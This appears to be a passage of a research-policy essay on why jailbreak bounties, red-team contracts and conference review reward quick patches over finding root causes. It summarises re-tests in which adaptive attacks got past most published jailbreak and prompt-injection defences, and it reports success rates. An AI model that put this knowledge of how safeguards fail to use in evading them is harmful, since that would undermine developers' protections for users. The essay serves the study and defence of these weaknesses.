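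But a jailbreak that works on many questions may still be a single technique. The developer can train a classifier that blocks it but misses slightly reworded versions. To reward work on the underlying cause, a programme could pay testers who show that several techniques succeed for the same reason, or pay again when a variant defeats the patch. Anthropic requires a jailbreak to be "novel", which lets the company decide whether such a variant counts.

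Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, also takes breadth into account. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model performs like an expert or greatly speeds one up |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
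| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak offers no capability gain, scoring stops and the level is 0.

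The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is at a particular moment. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores 0, even though the model behaves the same way. These scores help a company decide what to patch first, but a low-scoring jailbreak may share its cause with one that becomes dangerous once a more capable model has the same weakness.

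Anthropic can raise the provisional level but not lower it. It may raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch, which gives deep faults some extra priority. Anthropic uses the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it makes no similar promise to investigate the cause.

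The discoverability axis may also give trusted testers some reason to publish a technique if they want a faster response. Its score stays lower if they keep it secret and rises to the maximum if they post it online, and the cyber channel doesn't pay them to wait. Anthropic could avoid this by using its discretion to raise the level of serious private reports.

### Who grades the reports and who may publish them

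The developer judges the results in all these programmes. Anthropic grades biology jailbreaks with an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that testers can't see such rubrics and that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. They don't say how many reports developers have graded too low. An NDA may weaken that motive to understate severity, since a developer can pay for a jailbreak without the public learning of it.

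They want developers to publish their rubrics and let testers appeal to an independent expert. Later, an outside organisation would receive reports, grade them, pass them to every affected company and publish how long each fix took. Publishing fix times would encourage fast patches unless the organisation also published how often variants of the reported failure still worked after each fix.

Rules on publication differ even within Anthropic. In its biology programme, testers need the company's consent to describe a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed, although Anthropic may publish the data they submit. In its security bounty and cyber channel, testers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they can also report the same problem to other developers. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, but its bounty staff often say that its payments don't oblige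 researchers to keep quiet.

Secrecy is more justified for biological weapons than for most software flaws, because a prompt that no longer works on one company's model may still get dangerous instructions out of another's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret. They object to agreements that last indefinitely and don't clearly allow a tester to warn other affected developers. They would let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

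Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) hinder research into the causes of failures because only the developer can compare all the reports and look for a common weakness. Testers also can't earn academic credit for attacks they can't publish, and some may decline to take part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but was put off by the agreement, though a few online comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away.

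### What software security found about variants

Software companies have run bug bounties for much longer, and security researchers have measured how often incomplete repairs leave room for new attacks. Project Zero, a team at Google, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), Maddie Stone of Project Zero reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to already public flaws. For some, attackers only had to change a line or two of an earlier exploit. In her review of 2022, *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), Stone counted 17 variants of earlier flaws among 41 zero-days.

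The share of variants rose from 25% to 41%, but the numbers are so small that the rise could be chance. The counts also include only detected attacks, and defenders may recognise an attack more easily when it resembles one they have seen. Still, fixing the earlier flaws more thoroughly might have prevented many of these attacks. The counts don't show whether bounties encouraged the incomplete repairs.

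Project Zero changed its disclosure rules partly because of this problem. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but until 2020 it often published sooner if a patch came out early. In *Policy and Disclosure: 2020 Edition*, Tim Willis explained that vendors had sometimes patched a symptom without considering variants of the flaw, and that pressure for speed could make this worse. Under the new policy, a vendor that released a patch after 20 days would normally have another 70 to look for variants before Project Zero published the details.

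The team also publishes root-cause analyses of zero-days. Its template has space for the faulty code, possible variants and structural changes that could eliminate the whole type of flaw. Anyone can use these reports to search for related faults, whereas the NDAs in the biology programmes prevent outsiders from using their findings this way.

Microsoft has paid outsiders for broader defences. In 2012 it awarded the $200,000 top prize in its BlueHat contest to Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student who had designed a way to detect attacks that string together fragments of a program's own code. The next year it began offering up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated the protections built into Windows, plus up to $50,000 for an idea for defending against it.

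That second bounty paid an attacker to keep working on the problem after breaking in. An AI developer could do the same by adding a bonus for a defence that also stops attack variants the tester hasn't seen. The developer would still have to check that the defence lasted. In *ROP is Still Dangerous* (2014), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to get around Pappas's method. AI developers would also need to give testers more access, because the leading chatbots run on their developers' servers, whereas anyone can examine Windows on their own computer.

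AI may give software companies more reason to pay for finding complex flaws. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes Google shifting its rewards towards such flaws as it deals with a flood of AI-generated reports. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its bounty programmes in 2025, but its AI-related rewards came to only about $430,000 in the two years to October 2025. Language models can also generate jailbreaks in bulk, so a programme that pays for each one could receive too many reports to handle.

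### Can a few examples block a whole class?

Google also believes that jailbreaks need slower repairs than a bounty report usually prompts. In a statement quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It wants people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead of filing bounty reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons record details Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training", such as the model version.

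On this account, Google excludes jailbreaks because it prefers to work on causes. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found no place to describe how a jailbreak worked and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. A tester who understands why a jailbreak works therefore can't use the buttons to tell Google, even though the explanation could help with the long-term work on causes.

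Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that the work need not take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested the method that Anthropic now uses to retrain its classifiers on variations of a reported jailbreak. Given one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using modified versions of those strategies by a factor of more than 15.

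A fifteenfold reduction would cut a 30% success rate to 2%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. This test and Anthropic's later trial of the same approach were both static evaluations, so attackers who adapted to the classifier might do better.

Other evidence suggests that attackers can usually find another way past a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that his team broke the safeguards of every leading model it tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to break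 some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

Davies attributes these gains to engineering work on safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to break. This supports Google's view that strong protection takes sustained effort. But *Rapid Response* shows that a developer can quickly block most jailbreaks of a known class, so the need for long-term work is a poor reason to reject reports of specific jailbreaks. A quick classifier can protect users while researchers study why the technique worked, and a detailed report helps with both.

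### Red-team contracts

A red-team contract can remove the penalty for studying causes. A tester on a day rate earns as much for explaining one failure as for finding the next. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage similarly keeps workers from neglecting tasks that aren't measured. But the client usually decides which model and harms the contract covers, and when the work ends. If the contract ends at launch, the most useful thing testers can deliver is a list of failures that the developer can patch by then. Paying them to continue after launch would give them time to look for causes that could affect the next model.

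Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to the findings but dispute how severe they are, decide alone when to improve safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave has seen this first-hand, but he has an interest in giving outside testers more influence. Their article doesn't identify the developers or the contracts, so readers can't tell how common the problem is or whether a developer had good reasons to disagree.

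Developers may also control what testers publish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because the company had shared sensitive information with METR. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, so even unpaid testers may have to let a developer control what they publish in return for access.

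## How does a lower attack rate become a published paper?

Academic researchers can usually publish a defence without a developer's permission, but they have to convince reviewers. In machine learning, much of a researcher's reputation depends on papers at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where a few volunteers read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. A paper on a defence against jailbreaks needs a result that reviewers can assess, and the easiest to produce is a lower attack success rate.

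Researchers take a set of known attacks, often from earlier papers, and run them on a model. They then add their defence, run the same attacks again and report how far the success rate has fallen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this reuse of fixed attacks as common practice in research on language models.

### The result that reviewers see

In an invented example, researchers run 200 fixed attacks on a model and 120 succeed. With their defence in place, only 4 succeed, so the attack success rate falls from 60% to 2%. The true rate for attacks of this kind could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, but even 5% would be a large improvement. A conference accepts the paper. Months later, other researchers who know how the defence works test it again, revising their attacks whenever one fails, and get harmful answers to 90 of 100 requests.

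Both results can be correct. The 2% comes from a static evaluation and is the share of attempts that succeeded. The 90% comes from an adaptive evaluation and is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, when attackers could try each request many times. Even at a constant 2% per attempt, 114 independent attempts per request would reach 90%, and attackers who learn from their failures should need fewer.

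Readers can also give the defence too much credit for the 2%, because the model refused 80 of the 200 attacks without it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two contributions in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, which tested a real filter in front of two open models. Out of 100 disguised harmful requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced less than half of the refusals. When the researchers gave the filter the undisguised requests, it blocked 98, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. A filter in real use would not see the undisguised requests, but the researchers found that publicly released test code can supply them by accident. A paper affected by this would report the better number in good faith.

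Reviewers see only the static result because usually no other result exists when the paper is submitted. Running 200 fixed attacks takes 200 queries to the defended model. According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard automated attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a single short piece of attack text. Authors also have little to gain from attacking their own defence thoroughly, since a successful attack would undermine the result they hoped to publish.

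Reviewers have little time to run the missing test themselves. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) give them four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, the same timeline as the main conference. NeurIPS suggests that reviewers use the checklist included with each paper, and ICML asks them to read "carefully, critically, and with empathy". This advice is general, so a defence paper's reviewers will ask for adaptive testing only if one of them thinks of it.

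### What happened when others tested the defences again

The problem is older than chatbots. For years, researchers tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images with barely noticeable changes that make the classifier give the wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. It left out two others that offered mathematical proofs and one that claimed to stop only attackers who can't see inside the model.

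Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the model's gradient, which attackers usually use to work out how to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. Standard attacks therefore failed, but the images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around the missing gradient and broke six of the defences completely and one partly. Four of the defended classifiers then had 0% accuracy on the altered images.

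The seven defences worked like fast patches, but ICLR also accepted a sturdier defence that year. It trained the classifier on new attacks generated throughout training. The classifier kept 47% accuracy in the re-test, which did not contradict the paper's claims.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that almost no defence papers included adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The paper credits community efforts and guidelines, and the speed of the change suggests that research norms can shift within a few years.

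The new tests were often weak, however. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and got past all of them using only previously published techniques. Many of the original authors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. When Tramèr's team contacted them, all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The team picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail. But it chose them before it knew the results, and it reported every one.

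Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nonetheless started to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that a defence was sound.

When researchers turned to language models, they largely went back to testing defences against fixed attacks. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

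| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker shouldn't know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, and every attempt to redirect Data Sentinel's model worked |

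The first three approaches are the kinds of repair developers use. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In the scenarios where they compared the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans as a group succeeded every time.

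These numbers are for a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, so their results don't measure how much harder it made an attacker's job. They accept that filters are useful against casual misuse. The three large re-tests are also not fully independent, since Carlini was an author of all three and Tramèr of two. But other groups have reported similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, cites a re-test by Zhan and colleagues in which attackers got past all eight published defences more than half the time.

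The pattern has continued in 2026. JBShield, a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, had a reported attack success rate of 0% on one open model, even when the attack was modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better modification, which succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then proposed a replacement defence, against which an adaptive attack succeeded 7% of the time. The replacement may well be better, but as with JBShield, the people who proposed the defence also decided how hard to attack it.

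*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences on a small open model against fixed and adaptive attacks. The average attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which did best against the fixed attacks, let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the same three let through between 71% and 96%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also used different attackers, and an "adaptive" attack can involve anything from a brief effort to an enormous one.

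A conference that required only an adaptive test would therefore invite weak ones, as happened by 2020. One remedy is to fix the attacker's effort in advance. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) offers a shared set of tests in which the attacking model, the number of attempts and the definition of success are explicit settings, so readers can see how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues want authors to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. They also argue that no experiment can prove a defence secure, and that it can at most show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

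### A rule that anyone can check

These re-tests don't show why the defences failed. Harmful answers might be hard to define, or it might be hard to make a model obey even a clear definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated these two explanations by forbidding the model to write the word "purple", a rule that needs no interpretation.

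The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue, and kept 285 of them for testing. Before fine-tuning, three small open models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, all three avoided it every time, and a paper could have ended with that perfect score.

The researchers next attacked the models with an automated method, and the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. After the researchers trained them on examples of these attacks, the models again resisted every new attack made in the same way, which would have been a second perfect score if the testing had stopped there. But when the researchers ran the automated method again on the newly trained models, they avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time. Three defences that check or rewrite the user's prompt did little better,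 at between 0% and 37.5%.

Kim and colleagues gave their attackers full access to three small models. Users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have that access, and the models behind those products are much larger. One of the three small models resisted the attacks until the attackers dropped the conversation format it had seen in training. The experiment still shows that a vague definition isn't the only reason for failure, because this definition was exact.

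A simple program can enforce the rule by searching each answer for the word before the user sees it. This filter doesn't change the model, but it stops every variant of this failure, so it is a deep repair by the test of variants. It works because a program can recognise a violation with certainty.

Harm is much harder to recognise, so researchers commonly use another model as an automated judge. Kim and colleagues showed how easily a defence can exploit such a judge. They used the one from a toxic-language benchmark as a filter on five models. Measured toxicity, which had ranged from 32% to 92%, fell to zero, with no loss on an ordinary question-answering test. The perfect score was guaranteed, because the filter removed exactly what the judge would have counted. A filter made from a different benchmark's judge blocked 64.3% of one model's answers to harmless questions.

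*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why progress on language models is hard to measure. Another is that developers update their models without announcing it. A fast patch can make an experiment impossible to repeat, because the version the researchers tested no longer exists.

They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem work on narrower questions with exact definitions. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They blame much of the past decade's slow progress on the pursuit of better benchmark numbers, which they say led to improvised defences that later failed. They propose to test each type of harm separately, use models that anyone can download,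 and keep shared leaderboards.

Some real problems are already narrow enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from a model. The researchers tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When an ordinary program checked each answer before it reached the user, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. As with "purple", the program could compare the answer with something definite.

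Controls on what an AI agent may do can also withstand adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on one such control, which operates outside the model, succeeded 4.2% of the time in a static test and 2.6% in an adaptive one. The experiment was small, preliminary and not peer reviewed, but it is evidence against the idea that every defence fails once attackers adapt.

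Rando and colleagues acknowledge that narrow problems have a drawback. Adversarial examples for images are a narrow problem with exact rules, yet they remain largely unsolved after a decade. A precise definition lets researchers see whether they are making progress, but it doesn't make progress easy. It may also lead them to study whatever they can define, while the harms that matter most stay vague.

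### Attack papers chase scores too

Researchers who attack models also have an easy number to improve. Javier Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher accuracy. Rando complains that many papers alter a known method and report a success rate perhaps 5% higher. Researchers who test defences mostly still use the original version of one well-known automated attack and ignore its slightly improved successors, which suggests to him that the improvements were worth little.

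Rando wants a jailbreak paper to reveal a kind of weakness nobody knew about, preferably in a system whose makers claim it is robust. He sees very little value in showing that a small change makes a patched attack work again, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

That standard would discourage repetitive papers, but it would also remove a reward for checking patches. Researchers know that patches are generally shallow, but they rarely know how many variants of an attack a particular patch stops. Someone has to test the variants to find out, and under Rando's advice the result would seldom deserve a paper. A public database of re-tests might be a better place for it.

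Rando reports that some colleagues thought even incremental papers bring people into the field who may later do something more important, and he largely agrees. Others pointed out that real systems are becoming harder to break. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many layers, which protect users without explaining why the models are vulnerable. His essay is an expert's impression, and he did not count how many papers fit his description. Schwinn and colleagues' shared leaderboards could even encourage the contest he dislikes, unless they rank defences by how well they survive new attacks.

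### Do reviewers favour defences at all?

A lower attack rate may not be an easy route to publication, since papers on defences are less common than papers on attacks. Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers have more reason to write about attacks. Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 academic reviews of AI security and privacy and sorted them by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

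The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies greatly by venue. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI conferences and journals published 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers, which is close to even. Several of the largest AI conferences published more defence papers than attack papers.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
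|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | AI | 0.95 |
| ICML | AI | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | AI | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. Another, on attacks by outsiders who can't see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio would be 1.92 without the first review and 1.10 without the second. Defences with mathematical guarantees also suit AI conferences especially well, so the first review may explain much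 of the surplus of defences at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

Zhang counted papers in another 21 surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers averaged 2.15 but ranged from 0.3 to 5.1. Attack papers probably outnumber defence papers overall, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Zhang attributes this to reviewers holding defences to a stricter standard. An attack paper needs to show only that one model fails under some conditions, while a defence paper has to show that the defence works on many models and against many attacks, including ones adapted to it, without making the model slow or unhelpful. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A defence may also look temporary even when it works, because readers expect someone to break it.

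jeybird248, a student researcher, writes in *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* that when a defence blocks 95% of attacks, reviewers ask about the other 5%, then about an attack that came out two weeks ago, then about other kinds of model. The student has spoken to several researchers who left defence work because the standard was so much higher than for work on attacks. This is anecdotal, and people whose papers were rejected may overstate how unfair the reviewers were.

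Neither source has data on rejected papers, which would be the best evidence of a double standard. Suppose a conference accepts 50 of 100 attack papers and 60 of 400 defence papers. It publishes more defences than attacks, even though it accepts only 15% of defence papers and 50% of attack papers. Conversely, attack papers may be more common at security conferences simply because more people submit them.

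Zhang gives reasons for the gap that don't involve reviewers. A university laboratory can demonstrate an attack with modest equipment, whereas a practical defence may require changes to a company's whole system. Companies also tend to keep their defences secret. Zhang considers whether a young field needs to find its weaknesses before it can fix them, but doubts that this explains everything, because the gap in these citations widened between 2017 and 2022 as the field matured.

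If Zhang is right about the standard, conferences don't simply reward quick defences. Reviewers may instead be strict but ask for the wrong evidence. They might ask for results on a two-week-old attack, which adds one more fixed attack, or on three more models, which repeats the same static test. Authors can meet both demands without anyone trying to break the defence. That would explain how conferences could reject many defence papers and still accept the thirteen whose defences Tramèr and colleagues bypassed. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the acceptance rates of papers with weak and strong tests.

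Zhang leaves open how conferences should change their incentives. The student suggests that reviewers should favour a paper whose defence stops 60% of known attacks, and which explains why it fails on the other 40%, over one that claims to stop 95% on a narrow benchmark. This would reward authors for providing an explanation, which a lower attack rate alone does not give.

Zhang's numbers can't show whether conferences already reward explanations. Zhang labelled papers as attack, defence or "Other", and left the "Other" papers out of the analysis. These were surveys, datasets and any paper whose main contribution was neither offensive nor protective. A study of why safety training fails could easily have been labelled "Other". Other research into causes may be among the attacks. Athalye and colleagues diagnosed a single flaw behind seven defences, but they demonstrated it by breaking those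 defences, so their paper would probably count as an attack.

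## Is research into causes credited less, or only later?

Zhang's count left out many explanatory papers, so it can't show whether researchers are worse off for studying causes. People who say they are usually combine three claims: research into causes takes longer, it fails more often, and it earns less credit even when it succeeds. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs a different remedy. Longer grants would help with slow work and journals that publish failures would help with risky work, but neither would persuade reviewers who think an explanation is worth less than a defence.

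Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence paper takes six months and has a 60% chance of success, while a study of causes takes two years and has a 30% chance. If every success earns one unit of credit, the defence earns an average of 1.2 units a year and the study 0.15. The study would need eight times as much credit per success to match the defence, because it takes four times as long and is half as likely to succeed. Even if explanations earned five times as much credit as defences, researchers would still do better with defences, so prizes for explanations don't rule out a strong incentive to avoid looking for them.

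Credit can also arrive too late to be useful. If a doctoral student spends three years on a project and other researchers take four more to cite it, she will probably have applied for jobs before the citations appear. A hiring committee can't take those citations into account, so the late credit may help her little more than no credit would.

### Novel papers and late citations

The best evidence on late credit comes from science in general, and it concerns novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 research articles from 2001 for 15 years. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. A new pair added more to the score if the journals had little in common:

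novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs.

The similarity of two journals runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how often earlier papers had cited each of them alongside the same other journals. One of the 2001 articles showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, and nine were new. Its score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. It was also research into a cause, since doctors had used the drug widely without knowing how it worked.

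Most papers aren't novel in this sense, and 89% of those in the data had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues compared these papers with the "highly novel" top 1% in each field, controlling for field, number of authors and number of references.

| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited | 57% higher |
| Among the 10% most cited, rather than the middle 80% | 18% higher |
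| Among the 10% least cited, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by their own field | No clear difference |

A 57% increase in the odds means that if 1 in 100 ordinary papers becomes a big success, about 1.6 in 100 highly novel ones do. The novel papers also did poorly more often, which supports the claim about risk, though the difference was modest.

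In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Papers with a more moderate novelty score took at least nine years to pull ahead. In their own fields, highly novel papers were at a disadvantage for seven years and then only caught up. Reviewers and hiring committees mostly come from a researcher's own field, so they may be the slowest to value her work.

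Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factors were about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations received by its papers from the previous two years, so an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject papers that gain citations slowly. The 17% gap appears only after statistical adjustments. Without them, novel papers were on average in journals with higher impact factors. Researchers may also have chosen not to submit novel papers to leading journals. But even in high-impact journals, novel papers gained citations slowly, so the choice of journal can't explain the whole delay.

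Other studies found resistance to novel work before publication. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises research on about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to accept more novel manuscripts. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave highly novel research proposals lower scores.

This evidence is only indirect for AI safety, because novel research and research into causes only partly overlap. An explanation of a jailbreak may draw on familiar papers, and a routine defence may borrow an idea from a distant field. AI researchers also post papers online before review, which could shorten the delay in credit. Still, the citation data show that work can be undervalued for years and later prove unusually influential, so low early credit is poor evidence that a line of research has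 failed.

### Grants that allow for failure

A funder can protect slow work by waiting longer before judging results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it phases the money out over two years. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, typically funds a specified project for three to five years, and the money stops if the grant isn't renewed.

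The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared how output changed over time for its appointees and for similarly accomplished scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimate that an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The increase at both extremes suggests that they took bigger risks.

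The estimate is for the whole package, and five years is not much longer than a government grant, so freedom to change direction, the soft landing and the institute's prestige may matter more than length. The institute's selectors may also have seen promise that the statistical matching did not capture, although that would not easily explain the extra flops. A funder that extended its grants to five years but still demanded a fixed list of results might get little of the benefit.

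### How rewards for output spread weak methods

Researchers may do hasty work even if none of them responds to incentives. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) showed this with a simulation of 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and can publish a new result only if it is positive. Laboratories vary in their effort to avoid mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies.

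In each round, a laboratory with effort e starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e).

If the hypothesis is false, the study nevertheless gives a positive result with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W) × e),

where W is the chance of detecting a true effect. With W fixed at 0.8, the two formulas give the following averages for laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published |
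|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 |

In the table, the most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but 88% of its papers are wrong and readers can't tell which.

At the end of each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with occasional small changes. The methods of productive laboratories therefore spread. Over a million rounds effort collapsed, although no laboratory decided to be less careful.

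Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check each other's results. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores, so they founded most of the new laboratories.

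To check the simulation, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (*Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, 2023) had a programmer rebuild it from the written description. This exposed a coding error that had made the original program ignore changes in how often each laboratory chose to replicate. With the error fixed, replications made up nearly all studies for a time, because a careless replication was an easy way to publish. Then effort fell far enough that careless new research was rewarded more, and the simulation ended with the same result. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusions.

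In this model, a defence that looks strong against fixed attacks but fails against adaptive ones resembles a false positive. Laboratories that skip the more demanding adaptive tests can publish more defences, and their students learn to work the same way. Fast patches could spread through the field this way even if all its researchers sincerely want to find causes.

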